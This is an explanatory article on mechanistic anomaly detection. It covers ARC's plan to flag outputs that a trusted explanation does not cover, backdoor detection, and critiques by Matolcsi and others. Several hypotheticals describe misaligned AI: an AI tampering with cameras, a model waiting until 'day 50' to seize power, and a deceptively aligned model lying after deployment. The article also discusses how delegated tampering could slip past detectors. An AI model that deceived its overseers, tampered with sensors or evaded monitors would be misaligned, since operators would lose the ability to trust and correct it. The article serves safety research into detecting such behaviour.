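# Detecting anomalous mechanisms in neural networks: worst-case guarantees and empirical detectors

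## What a mechanistic anomaly is and what a detector can promise

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the task of noticing when a neural network produces an output by an unusual internal process. A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights, which training adjusts until the network gives the right outputs on a set of examples. Anyone who has the correct answers can check the outputs, but checking how the network produced them is much harder, and different processes can often produce the same output. This matters when an ordinary-looking output hides a failure. For instance, an attacker may have planted a secret response in the network, or training may have produced a rule that agrees with the intended one on every example anyone examined but differs from it later.

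The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works mostly on AI safety theory, introduced the problem in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). Its opening example is a model that predicts camera images of a diamond in a vault, where the image can look the same whether the diamond stays put or someone tampers with the cameras. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, ARC researcher Mark Xu compared the problem to quality control in a factory, which can measure its widgets and reject any that lies several standard deviations from the average, without needing a list of the ways a widget can be bad. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to do the same for a system's reasoning, in cases where measuring its behavior would show nothing unusual.

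### The task

An instance of the task has a function $f$, usually a trained network, and a trusted set of inputs on which the defender takes $f$'s behaviour to be normal. Given a new input $x^*$, the detector must judge whether the internal process that accounts for $f$'s behaviour on the trusted set also accounts for $f(x^*)$. If it does not, $x^*$ is a mechanistic anomaly. In ARC's original, quantitative statement, $f$ returns a number that varies around its mean $\mathbb{E}[f]$ on the trusted data, and the question is how much of the deviation $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ comes from the normal reasons for that variation.

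The person building the detector may also have new inputs, but no labels showing which are anomalous. In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik Jenner (2024) counts this lack of labels among the main difficulties. With labels, one could use ordinary supervised learning and train a classifier on normal and anomalous examples.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, note that the trusted set for their detector must contain samples whose underlying mechanisms the defender trusts, and correct outputs alone do not establish that. If the network produced some of those outputs through an unwanted mechanism, the detector will learn to treat that mechanism as normal.

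### A network with two routes to "safe"

Suppose a network labels photographs of building sites "safe" or "unsafe". It has two internal features, A and B, and outputs "safe" whenever at least one of them is active. Feature A responds to a closed guard rail, and feature B responds to a ladder standing to the left of a yellow crate. A is active in about half of the trusted photographs, and B is active in none. Many of these photographs contain ladders and crates, but never in the arrangement that activates B. The short explanation "safe exactly when A is active" therefore fits every output on the trusted set.

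A new photograph is well lit and dull, with an open rail and a ladder to the left of a yellow crate. Only B is active, and the network outputs "safe". The account from the trusted set predicts "unsafe" here, so the output came from a mechanism that played no part in the trusted behaviour, which makes the photograph a mechanistic anomaly. A detector might find unfamiliar internal activity, or it might fit a simpler model to $f$'s trusted outputs and flag the photograph because the simpler model disagrees with $f$ on it. The output alone would not reveal the anomaly, since half the trusted photographs also produce "safe", and neither would a list of the objects in the picture, since none of them are new.

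Two other cases are easy to confuse with this one. In one, a photograph shows a site under heavy snow, unlike anything in the trusted set, with the rail closed and A active. The input is unusual, but the network handled it in the usual way. In ARC's formulation, the goal is to find outliers in how $f$ treats an input, and $f$ may behave normally on an outlier input and anomalously on an innocuous one. Xu gave Filan an arithmetic example, in which a network adds two numbers larger than any it met in training, using the same algorithm as before, and a detector should raise no alarm.

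In a photograph where the rail is closed but a loose beam hangs over the path, feature A is active and "safe" is wrong, yet the network reached that answer by the normal mechanism. The site with the ladder and the crate, on the other hand, may be safe, in which case the output is correct but still anomalous. A perfect detector of anomalous mechanisms would therefore let some errors through and flag some correct answers. ARC lists a similar case for language models, in which a model is asked whether at least one of two propositions is true. It answers "yes" on all the familiar cases because it classifies the first as true, and on the new case because it classifies the second as true.

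### Backdoors, triggers and when the detector gets to look

In a network that nobody has tampered with, it is hard to know for certain which route produced an output, so researchers usually plant a second route. A backdoor is a change that makes a model behave differently on particular inputs, and a trigger is an input that sets off that behaviour. If an attacker had added feature B on purpose, B would be the backdoor and the photograph with the ladder and the crate would be a trigger. Keenan and colleagues defend this practice, arguing that nobody can reliably obtain models that reason abnormally without a planted backdoor, whereas a backdoor supplies a known anomalous mechanism to test against. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, caution that work on backdoors typically assumes that a rare codeword or pattern causes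 the bad behaviour, while mechanistic anomaly detection is supposed to work without such assumptions.

When ARC posed the problem, it expected flagging a trigger as it arrives to be "radically easier" than finding a backdoor in a model with no trigger at hand. Someone inspecting the building-site network before release would have to find, among all possible photographs, the one arrangement that flips the output, or determine from the weights that such an arrangement exists. A detector that runs alongside the network only has to determine whether the photograph it is given is anomalous.

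Some theory supports that expectation. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* (2024) describes an earlier cryptographic construction in which no feasible inspection of a model, even of its weights, can reveal whether it contains a backdoor. The construction's inventors also gave a run-time defence, which averages the model's output over random perturbations of the input and works if the model is smooth enough. A detector that waits for the trigger has to act before the output does any harm.

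Detectors also differ in how many new inputs they see at once. In online detection, inputs arrive one at a time, and the detector must judge each one immediately, with only the trusted set for comparison. In offline detection, the detector has a batch of unlabelled new inputs. The batch helps because anomalies often share a mechanism. Forty photographs that all pass through feature B resemble one another inside the network, and the cluster they form is easier to spot than any single member. Johnston and colleagues suggest offline detection for lower-stakes settings, where it is enough to collect examples of bad behaviour as they occur and make it rarer over time, and online detection for high-stakes settings, where the behaviour must be caught the first time it appears.

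### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

Most detectors give each input a number, the anomaly score, and flag the input if the score exceeds a threshold. For example, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, summarised a model's internal state on each input as a list of numbers. Their score was the distance of that list from the centre of the trusted examples, scaled by the spread of those examples. A false alarm is a normal input that the detector flags, and a miss is an anomalous input that it doesn't flag. Raising the threshold can only reduce false alarms and add misses.

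Researchers often report a figure that does not depend on the threshold. AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counted as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{anom}} > s_{\text{norm}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{anom}} = s_{\text{norm}}).$$

A detector that scores inputs at random gets an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and one that ranks every anomaly above every normal input gets 1. A high AUROC can be misleading, as in a hypothetical test with 100 normal inputs, 10 anomalous inputs and only five distinct scores.

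| Anomaly score | Normal inputs | Anomalous inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 35 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 7 |
| 0.90 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 3 |

There are 1,000 pairs of one anomalous and one normal input. The three anomalies at 0.95 outrank all 100 normal inputs, giving 300 pairs, and the seven at 0.80 outrank 95 each, giving 665, so the AUROC is 0.965. If the operator can tolerate almost no false alarms and flags only scores above 0.90, the detector misses seven of the ten anomalies, even though most readers would take an AUROC of 0.965 to mean a very good detector. With a threshold of 0.5, it misses none but flags 5% of normal inputs, which is 50,000 false alarms a day on a service with a million normal requests a day. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use, and the few normal inputs with very high scores barely affect it.

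False alarms are much easier to control than misses. The trusted set is full of normal inputs, so an operator can set the threshold to flag, say, 5% of them, a strategy Keenan and colleagues suggest. Xu made a stronger argument to Filan. Suppose new inputs come from the same distribution as a million trusted ones, and the detector flags every mechanism it has not seen before. Any harmless mechanism much more common than one in a million would probably have appeared in the trusted set, so the false-alarm rate should be of the order of one in a million. This reasoning holds only for one rare mechanism at a time, because the rates of thousands of rare, harmless mechanisms would add up.

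It also depends on new inputs resembling the trusted ones, and they may well not. Mallen and colleagues fitted their detector to easy questions and tested it on hard ones, because in practice people may be able to vouch only for the easy cases. The miss rate is even harder to establish. Measuring it requires anomalies, and a defender who has only trusted data has none, so the rate has to come from constructed test cases or from a proof.

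### Two kinds of claim

A proof and a test support claims with different logical forms. A proof can support a worst-case guarantee, which is the claim that there is a detector $V$ whose error is at most $\delta$ against every attack $a$ in a class $\mathcal{A}$. A test supports the empirical claim that $V$ had measured errors $e_1, \dots, e_k$ against the attacks $a_1, \dots, a_k$ that the researchers tried.

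The strength of the guarantee depends on the order of its quantifiers. The detector comes first, and the attacker may choose an attack with full knowledge of it. If the order were reversed, the claim would be "for every attack there is some detector that catches it", which is far weaker because a defender would have to know the attack to know which detector to run. In 2022, ARC proposed making backdoor experiments harder by having the defender commit to a detection algorithm before the attacker decides how to insert the backdoor.

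Christiano, Hilton and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for a formal game between an attacker and a defender. If the defender has unlimited computing power, reliable detection is possible exactly when the clean and the backdoored function disagree on a share of inputs that is small compared with one over the VC dimension of the function class (the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way). The theorem covers every function in the class, which no experiment could test. Keenan and colleagues tested their detector against seven image backdoor attacks, on four datasets, and against several backdoors in language models. They report better average results than the methods they compared it with, but these results don't cover a new attack designed by someone who has read the paper.

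A guarantee holds only within its assumptions, which have to restrict the attacker somehow. ARC acknowledges that an attacker without constraints always wins and that any particular constraint may be unrealistic. Experiments have the advantage of testing networks that exist, and they can reveal failures that a theorem about an idealised class would not. Johnston and colleagues tried a large variety of detectors on two language models and found that "no detector is effective across all models and tasks".

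### No agreed definition

Both kinds of claim depend on the term "anomalous mechanism," which has no generally accepted formal definition. Jenner thinks finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem.

Whether an input to the building-site network is anomalous depends on how we divide the network into mechanisms. The photograph with the ladder and the crate is anomalous if we describe the network as having two mechanisms, one for A and one for B, but not if we describe it as having a single mechanism that outputs "safe" when either feature is active. A very fine description makes every new photograph anomalous, since no two produce identical internal activity. If A and B are both active, it is also unclear whether B's contribution should count when A would have sufficed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks,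 notes that detection in real models likewise requires confidence about what constitutes an individual mechanism, and that one family of current decomposition methods identifies active features rather than mechanisms.

Filan asked Xu about a higher-stakes case, an AI system that every day goes through the same plan to cooperate until day 50 and then seize power. Its reasoning on day 50 is the same as before, so Filan asked what would be anomalous. Xu answered that the good behaviour in training depended on the check "is it before day 50?" always coming out true, and that a detector should flag the case where it comes out false. He granted that the same rule would also flag a harmless system that had only seen dates before 2023 and now encounters one in 2024. Whether such cases count as anomalies depends on how finely one describes a mechanism, and there is no settled rule for that.

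One cannot bound the errors of a detector for an undefined property. People who want proofs therefore have to choose a formal stand-in, such as a backdoor with a randomly chosen trigger, and a theorem about the stand-in applies to real anomalies only to the extent that they resemble it. In a later post, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writes that nobody has turned the original hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that work on it has mostly been deprioritized.

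Experimenters can proceed without a definition because they build the anomaly themselves and know which inputs contain it. They then measure how well a detector matches their labels, but it can match them for the wrong reason. Johnston and colleagues found a likely instance in an earlier set of test models, which answered correctly when the prompt named Alice and by a faulty rule when it named Bob. A detector could do well there by detecting the name. When the researchers trained and tested with a larger pool of names, detection got worse on most of the tasks. Jenner accepts that test cases with known answers might all be poor proxies for realistic ones, and that it might be hard to tell. He proposes using many benchmarks that isolate different difficulties, looking for methods that do well on all of them, and making the benchmarks harder by attacking the detectors directly.

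## The Alignment Research Center's plan to test outputs against an explanation

ARC's 2022 plan deals with the missing definition of a mechanism by using explanations instead. Paul Christiano, who wrote up the plan for ARC, proposed explaining why a network behaves in some regular way on the trusted set, then checking whether the same explanation covers its behavior on a new input. He wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, however strange the network's internal workings.

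### The normal reason for a diamond on camera

In the vault example, an AI guards the diamond. For each possible action, it uses the model to predict what the cameras would show. It then picks an action whose predicted footage shows the diamond in place, even if that action is tampering with the cameras. If the model predicts well, its internal activity presumably contains information about whether the diamond will actually stay there. ARC calls the problem of extracting that information "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK.

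The trusted set consists of situations in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault because it does stay there. The model's predictions on this set follow a very specific pattern. Millions of pixels form the image of a diamond, cameras at different angles agree, and the diamond looks the same from one moment to the next. Christiano wants an explanation, labeled $\pi$, that starts from the weights and the distribution of inputs and shows how they produce this pattern. For a model that simulates physics, $\pi$ might be that cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms, so the image is as stable as the atoms are. He sets aside the explanation that the developers trained the model to match reality, where diamonds stay put, because it appeals to the model's history, while the weights alone determine what the model computes.

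If the model predicts that a robber will swap the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the image doesn't change, but $\pi$ no longer explains it because the arrangement of atoms did change. $\pi$ also fails if the robber tampers with the cameras so that they no longer record light from the diamond. Christiano argues that $\pi$ would fail even if the fake were an atom-for-atom replica. In $\pi$, the atoms stay where they are because small disturbances can't shift them, but the swap is an enormous disturbance that happens to put everything back. If a robber kept the diamond on camera for the normal reason, Christiano thinks one could plausibly define that as not stealing it.

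### Explanations that fall short of proof

Christiano doesn't expect anyone to prove from a complex predictor's weights that a diamond present at one moment will probably be present at the next. The plan therefore needs a standard of explanation weaker than proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes what such a standard would require. A heuristic explanation is a formal account of why a quantity has the value it does. It supports a best estimate, which new information can overturn.

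The plan relies mainly on the presumption of independence. Given estimates of the averages $\mathbb{E}[X]$ and $\mathbb{E}[Y]$, and no information about how $X$ and $Y$ are related, the default estimate of $\mathbb{E}[XY]$ is $\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$, until someone points out a connection. Mathematicians reason this way about twin primes, which are pairs of primes $x$ and $x+2$. A random number up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$, so if the two events are independent, there should be about $N/\ln^2 N$ twin primes up to $N$. The same argument gives the same estimate for pairs $x$ and $x+1$, but there it is far too high, because one of the two numbers is always even. For twin primes, all the known corrections together raise the estimate by only about 30%. One of them is that if $x$ is an odd prime, $x+2$ is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. The argument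 also assigns a probability of 1 to there being infinitely many twin primes, but that probability doesn't account for connections nobody has noticed.

Christiano and colleagues call a program that reasons like this a heuristic estimator. It takes a formally defined quantity $X$ and a set of arguments $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ and returns a best guess, $\widetilde{\mathbb{E}}(X, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_n)$. Unlike a proof checker, which gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof, an estimator must always return a number, even with no arguments. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, and irrelevant or repeated arguments should not change its estimate. They knew of no estimator with all six.

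Running the network on a thousand inputs would give a good estimate of how often it predicts a safe-looking diamond, but it wouldn't show which part of the computation produces that pattern. A detector of anomalous mechanisms needs that information. Sampling would give the same estimate even if the network had been scrambled beyond understanding. Checking every possible input has a similar defect. It counts as a proof, but each step comes out right as if by coincidence, so the result is as surprising after the check as before. The paper tentatively suggests scoring an explanation by how likely it makes the phenomenon, minus a penalty for the explanation's length.

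### A small network in numbers

ARC's working example of an estimator was cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution, starting with means, then variances and covariances, then higher-order analogues. The method propagates some of these numbers through a network one operation at a time and presumes independence for whatever it doesn't track.

Take two independent inputs $x$ and $y$, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The network computes $u = 2x + y$ and $v = x + y$, and then outputs the product $w = uv$. The crudest version of the method tracks only means. Both $u$ and $v$ have mean 0, so it estimates the mean of $w$ as $0 \times 0 = 0$. Then someone points out that $u$ and $v$ share their inputs. Their covariance is $2 \times 1 + 1 \times 1 = 3$, and the revised estimate is

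$$\mathbb{E}[w] = \mathbb{E}[u]\,\mathbb{E}[v] + \text{Cov}(u,v) = 0 + 3 = 3,$$

which is exactly right. A further operation can still defeat it. If the network cubes $w$, which has mean 3 and variance 19, an estimator that goes no further than variances arrives at $3^3 + 3 \times 3 \times 19 = 198$. The true mean of $w^3$ is 432, and the missing 234 is the third cumulant of $w$, which the estimator presumed to be zero.

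The covariance of 3 has two parts, 2 that comes through $x$ and 1 that comes through $y$. The explanation can therefore be split into pieces, and one can delete a piece to see how much of the effect remains. Deleting the contribution from $y$, for example, lowers the estimate from 3 to 2. ARC's detection rule depends on being able to delete pieces of an explanation in this way.

Nobody could carry out this plan for a large network. In 2022, ARC was still trying to detect backdoors in the special case where tracking covariances already predicts a model's variance accurately. Mark Xu told Filan that the hardest step would be formalising explanations so that anyone could find them. He gave the whole plan a one-in-seven chance of working within about five years, and thought the most likely outcome was that ARC would get nothing. ARC says it has since reworked much of its agenda, but in *Returning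 to ARC* its executive director keeps the aim of finding such explanations and using them to detect misalignment.

### The rule for flagging an input

Suppose, then, that someone has an explanation of why the diamond so often appears safe. It will probably list many reasons, and some of them may be bad. Even if no one tampered with a camera anywhere in the trusted set, the model may have given tampering some small probability, and the best explanation of its predictions will then include tampering. The defender can't tell which of the reasons are bad. All the defender knows, from having prepared the trusted set with care, is that the bad ones add up to very little. ARC's rule works from that knowledge alone:

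1. Find an explanation $\pi$ of the behaviour on the trusted set. In the simplest case it consists of $N$ separate reasons with shares $p_1, \dots, p_N$ that add up to 1.
2. Choose a number $\varepsilon$ that is larger than the total share of the bad reasons.
3. Keep every sub-explanation, meaning every selection of the reasons, that still accounts for at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the behaviour. Any one of these could be the full set of good reasons.
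4. For a new input, work out how much of the output each of these sub-explanations accounts for, and take the smallest figure. If it is low, flag the input.

In symbols, where $c_S(x^*)$ is the fraction of the output on $x^*$ that the selection $S$ accounts for, the rule computes

$$m(x^*) = \min_{S:\ \sum_{k \in S} p_k \,\ge\, 1-\varepsilon} c_S(x^*),$$

and $1 - m(x^*)$ serves as the anomaly score.

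In this simple case, the rule detects every output that is due entirely to bad reasons. The bad reasons total less than $\varepsilon$, so one of the selections the defender keeps consists of exactly the good reasons. That selection contributes 0 to such an output, so the output's minimum over the kept selections is 0.

If three reasons account for 0.90, 0.0995 and 0.0005 of the behaviour, and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a selection of these reasons has to account for at least 0.999 of the behaviour.

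| Reasons in the selection | Share of trusted behaviour | Does the defender keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.0000 | Yes |
| 0.90 and 0.0995 | 0.9995 | Yes |
| 0.90 and 0.0005 | 0.9005 | No |
| 0.0995 and 0.0005 | 0.1000 | No |

No single reason is enough by itself, so the defender is left with two selections. One contains all three reasons, and the other omits only the reason with a share of 0.0005. If a new output is due to that reason, the minimum is 0 and the rule flags it. If it is due to either of the others, both selections account for it in full and it passes. An output due half to the reason with a share of 0.90 and half to the one with a share of 0.0005 would have a minimum of 0.5.

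If the same behaviour instead rests on 2,000 equally important, harmless reasons, each has a share of 0.0005. The defender can leave out any one or two of them and still keep at least 0.999 of the behaviour. Whichever reason is behind a new output, some such selection omits it, so the rule flags every ordinary input. ARC gives the example of a billion kinds of object permanence and an $\varepsilon$ of one in a billion, where the rule can't distinguish "object permanence type 79927168" from tampering. More generally, when each output has a single cause and new inputs resemble the trusted ones, the false-alarm rate is the combined share of all the harmless reasons that are individually no larger than $\varepsilon$. That rate could be close to zero or, as in the example with 2,000 reasons, 100%.

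ARC regards false alarms of this sort as mild and manageable, and suggests two remedies. The first is to use a smaller $\varepsilon$. With 2,000 reasons, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below 0.0005, and the defender would have to be sure that bad reasons were even rarer than that in the trusted set, which would be difficult. The second is to have the AI propose a distribution of plans in which the reasons for the diamond's safety occur about as often as in the trusted set. Any selection the defender keeps would then fail on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the plans, unless the mixture of reasons had shifted.

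The rule also has to restrict how reasons are selected, so that selecting them resembles picking terms out of a sum. If a sub-explanation could include "object permanence, except in this one photograph", it could leave out any single case while losing almost nothing else, and the rule would flag everything.

In the comments under ARC's post, Ramana Kumar raised the opposite worry, that the rule might flag too little. An explanation in terms of the model's circuits may not match what people mean by a diamond staying put. It might refer to a group of circuits that does something like object permanence on the trusted set, and still cover the model's prediction when the diamond is gone. Christiano replied that such an explanation does no harm as long as another one covers the trusted set but not the new case, because the rule takes the minimum over explanations. He could not think of a concrete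 situation in which every explanation covered both, and asked for an example.

Kumar then objected that this made the approach unfalsifiable, since it seemed to define "the model knows the diamond is gone" as "the usual explanation doesn't apply". Christiano disagreed, replying that the approach would be refuted by a model that carries out a complicated plan to tamper with the sensors when no heuristic argument distinguishes that plan from normal operation. He also offered a more general conjecture for others to try to refute, that if a circuit can produce an output by two clearly different mechanisms, some efficient algorithm can tell which one was at work. One example was a simple test for primes, which checks whether $x^n$ and $x$ leave the same remainder on division by $n$. Every prime passes, but so do certain rare composites called Carmichael numbers, which pass "by coincidence". Mathematicians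 have an efficient way to tell the two apart, although Christiano wondered whether that was just a lucky fact about numbers. His replies make Kumar's charge look too strong, but without a definition of explanation they rest mostly on the lack of a known counterexample.

### New but harmless actions

ARC considered a different kind of false alarm much more serious. The diamond can appear safe because nobody tries to steal it, because a clever defence stops somebody who tries, or because somebody tampers with the sensors. If the trusted set contains no robberies, the model may still be able to stop a robber, but clever defences account for as tiny a share of the trusted behaviour as tampering does. If each has a share of 0.0003 and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the defender can leave both out of the explanation, and the rule then flags a clever defence just as it flags tampering.

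ARC gave several reasons to continue anyway. An AI restricted to familiar mechanisms could still do superhuman work with them. In some applications, it may be enough to flag everything unfamiliar and have people review it. ARC also thought the problem might be solvable. Vaniver, a reader commenting on ARC's post, objected that important cases typically involve wanting things to happen for unusual reasons. For example, a new drug for an incurable cancer can't work "for the normal reason", because there are no earlier cures to compare it with. Christiano answered that one should want the patient to appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, but the patient can actually be healthy for any reason.

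Filan raised the same point with Xu, using the example of an AI that has always protected the diamond by building walls. It then meets the devil, who will take the diamond unless the AI beats him at chess. Xu granted that winning a chess game is probably a different mechanism from building a wall. Like Christiano, he proposed applying the test only to the last part, from the diamond to the camera image, without restricting the earlier part. In his analogy, the diamond stands for a person who is alive and well, and an AI that protects people will sometimes have to do new things, such as deflecting a meteor.

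In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a series of posts written after he had left ARC's theory team, Matolcsi (2025) doubted that anyone could draw the line between normal and anomalous cases in the right place. In one of his examples, a robber builds a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm, which shoots them down so that the diamond falls back where it was. Matolcsi found it hard to believe that any natural boundary would group this case with an uneventful night in the vault and still exclude camera tampering. He expected constant false alarms, perhaps whenever a robber brought a slightly different type of drill, while his former colleagues expected them only in more outlandish situations. He wasn't sure this disagreement was meaningful, since nobody had anything close to a working algorithm whose false alarms could be counted. In a reply in the comments, ARC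 put false alarms among the biggest objections.

### Two sensors with a common cause

ARC's first attempted solution uses a second sensor. With only a camera, "the normal reason for the image" could refer to any point along the chain of causes, from the absence of robbers to the light on the lens, and ARC concluded that the problem can't be solved in that case. But if the diamond also sits on a pressure plate, one can look for the point where the causes of the two readings meet.

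In an example Xu gave Filan, the diamond is in place in half of the trusted situations, so each sensor is on half the time. If the sensors were independent, both would be on 25% of the time, but both are on about 50% of the time. The difference is a covariance, as in the small network above, and the simple explanation is that the same diamond affects both sensors.

Sensors also misfire. If each sensor comes on by mistake in 2% of the situations without a diamond, independently of the other, both misfire together in 0.04% of those situations. These joint misfires make up about 0.04% of the cases in which both sensors are on. That is below an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1%, so the defender may leave joint misfires out of the explanation.

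The modified rule applies to the event "both sensors are on". As before, a sub-explanation must account for at least $1-\varepsilon$ of that event on the trusted set. It must also account for each of the two readings separately on the new input. Among the sub-explanations that meet both conditions, the rule selects the one that accounts for the least of "both sensors are on" for the new input.

Suppose a robber turns up for the first time and the AI builds a wall, which it has never done before. Any sub-explanation that accounts for the camera reading must include the step from the wall to a safe diamond. To account for the trusted set, it must also include the step from a safe diamond to both sensors being on together. These steps explain why both sensors are on, so the rule raises no alarm. If the AI tampers with the sensors instead, a sub-explanation can include the interference with the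 camera and with the plate but leave out their coincidence. It then accounts for each reading but not for the pair, so the rule flags the plan.

Xu also described a model that takes the positions of five levers as its input. Pulling the first three builds a wall that stops the robber, the fourth switches on one sensor, and the fifth switches on the other. Each pull costs a dollar. An AI whose only goal is to turn both sensors on will pull the fourth and fifth levers for two dollars. The modified rule is meant to reject that plan in favour of building the wall, which costs three.

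In this procedure, a sub-explanation can have the camera on and the plate on without having both on, which no probability distribution over real states of the world permits. Xu gave this as part of his answer when Filan asked why ARC didn't simply use the maximum-entropy distribution, the most uncertain distribution compatible with the known facts. Xu also objected that adding a gate that computes whether two inputs are both on would change the maximum-entropy estimates of the inputs themselves, even if the circuit never used the gate's result.

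Filan found a weakness in the claim that the two sensors' misfires have separate causes. If a capable AI intends to make both sensors show a diamond, its intention is a common cause of both readings, just as a real diamond would be. Xu replied that an explanation has to be more detailed than that, because wanting a reading doesn't produce it, and any actual plan must interfere with one sensor and then with the other. He said he found this area confusing. Filan also asked about harmless changes that improve the sensors, such as an AI making people healthier and therefore better at reading camera feeds. Xu suggested that people could add new sensors gradually and prepare a new trusted set each time. ARC mostly put the two-sensor idea on hold until it had a clearer idea of what an explanation is, and Matolcsi treats the two-sensor idea as a precursor to the one ARC adopted later.

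### The fragility of sensor tampering

The later proposal uses the fact that half-finished tampering leaves the sensors in disagreement. It flags an AI's plan if deleting some of the actions would make the model predict inconsistent camera views. If a plan tampers with two cameras and the second step is deleted, one camera shows a diamond and the other doesn't. Deleting the step that locks the door from a plan that really protects the diamond may let the robber take it, but all the cameras then show an empty vault. The test doesn't depend on whether the actions are familiar, so the heroic nanobots would pass.

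Matolcsi thought this idea was clever but was unsure what it had to do with explanations. One can delete or garble parts of an AI's plan, or add noise to its internal activity, without any theory of heuristic explanation, and he supported people who wanted to try that. A good explanation might give a more principled way to delete parts of a plan, but as far as he knew, ARC had never worked out how. He also noted that testing every subset of a plan's actions could take too much computation, since a plan with 30 actions has over a billion subsets, although he expected an efficient search could get around this.

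The proposal looks weaker if the AI delegates the tampering by hiring people or building a second AI. The delegation either happens or doesn't, so deleting half of the AI's own actions is unlikely to leave one camera altered and the other intact. ARC's answer, as Matolcsi understood it, was to delete pieces of the explanation for why the plan works, such as "the hired people will tamper with the second camera". He never understood how this would work. The explanation of an honest defence also contains statements such as "gravity is constant", and he did not know whether the predicted picture would stay consistent without that one. He acknowledged that he might be misrepresenting the proposal.

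In a 2026 reply under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, someone who had returned to ARC accepts part of the difficulty with delegation. If an AI builds another AI, the first will be uncertain whether the second is aligned, and ARC doesn't promise that all future systems will be aligned. ARC aims to align systems of the current kind and to give automated researchers the same help as human ones. This narrows the plan's goal but doesn't resolve the case of a present-day system that hires a few people to tamper with the cameras.

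Matolcsi's remaining objection is that the rule can flag honest plans. A robber may try to steal the diamond and hide the theft by tampering with every camera, while the AI defends the diamond and all the cameras. If half of the AI's actions are deleted, the robber tampers with half of the cameras. The picture becomes inconsistent, so the rule flags the AI. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

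### Safe distillation

ARC often works on an easier problem, which it calls safe distillation, where anomalies are clearly defined. A developer has a model $T$ that it trusts but that reasons at great length before answering, so it trains a faster model $U$ to solve the same tasks. $U$ may have learned to solve them honestly, or it may give good answers only until it detects that it is no longer in training. An anomaly is an input on which $U$ does something different from what $T$ would have done. The detector has to flag such inputs in about the time $U$ takes to run, so it cannot run $T$ to check. According to Matolcsi, ARC thinks any full solution would have to handle safe distillation.

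It might be possible because $U$ has learned to solve the same problems as $T$, so $U$ should contain whatever is needed to predict $T$'s answer, even when $U$ gives a different one. The vague plan was to match parts of $U$'s computation with parts of $T$'s that play the same role, and to read the honest answer from the matched parts.

Matolcsi was very pessimistic about finding such matches. Let $U$ be a strong chess program and $T$ the procedure that searches every line of play to the end, which takes exponential time. The two often choose the same move, but he couldn't imagine how the activity inside $U$ would correspond to the steps of $T$'s search. He thought less extreme cases were similarly hopeless, such as when $U$ answers in a single pass and $T$ writes out a long chain of reasoning. If the models can search the web, the explanation of why they agree has to include facts about what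 is on the web, so it is no longer a precise mathematical statement. He thought using a trusted model clarifies the question but doesn't help answer it.

The 2026 reply under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* addresses the point about brute facts. ARC was once willing to treat something like the value of a queen in chess as an unexplained regularity, so critics could ask why "the model tells the truth" shouldn't count as one too. ARC now expects to explain everything in a purely computational system. For example, it should be possible to predict how much less likely a model is to win after losing its queen, more accurately than by playing out games. Only data from outside the system would require facts that have to be learned without an explanation. If ARC succeeds, that would remove one of Matolcsi's reasons for doubt, but it wouldn't supply the missing match between $U$ and $T$.

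### A scheming model and its usual reason

Christiano hoped that the rule would also catch deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training for the sake of some other goal. ARC's example is a video-prediction model whose goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. In training, it concludes that it must predict accurately to survive. Once deployed, it gives false answers to help a robot rebellion. The same parts of the network are involved in both cases, but the answers vary for different reasons. On the trusted set, they vary with the model's beliefs about each video, while its decision to be honest stays fixed. After deployment, they vary with its strategy. If the rule flags the change, the operators can shut the system down and retrain it on the offending input, although Christiano noted that a shutdown might be catastrophic in some high-stakes settings.

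In a comment on ARC's post, Vikrant Varma objected that deceptive reasoning could be part of why the model behaves well on the trusted set, in which case $\pi$ would contain it. Christiano accepted the premise. Suppose that on every input the model considers whether to tell the truth or turn on its operators, and that on the trusted set it always chooses the truth. A sub-explanation can replace this deliberation with the constant answer "tell the truth" and explain the trusted behaviour just as well. When the model later decides to lie, that sub-explanation fails, and the rule flags the output. Xu made a similar argument to Filan about the AI that waits for day 50.

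Matolcsi was not convinced, because so much depends on how broadly one describes the reason for an action. A schemer that betrays its operators arguably does so for its usual reason, because it has always taken whichever action was most useful for gaining power in the long run. That used to mean being helpful and now means betraying them. Christiano's rule avoids this problem by taking the minimum, so that one narrow description is enough to raise the alarm. But the same preference for narrow descriptions makes the rule flag the wall, the nanobots and the first day of 2024, and Matolcsi never understood why ARC believed there must be a dividing line that catches the schemer without many false alarms.

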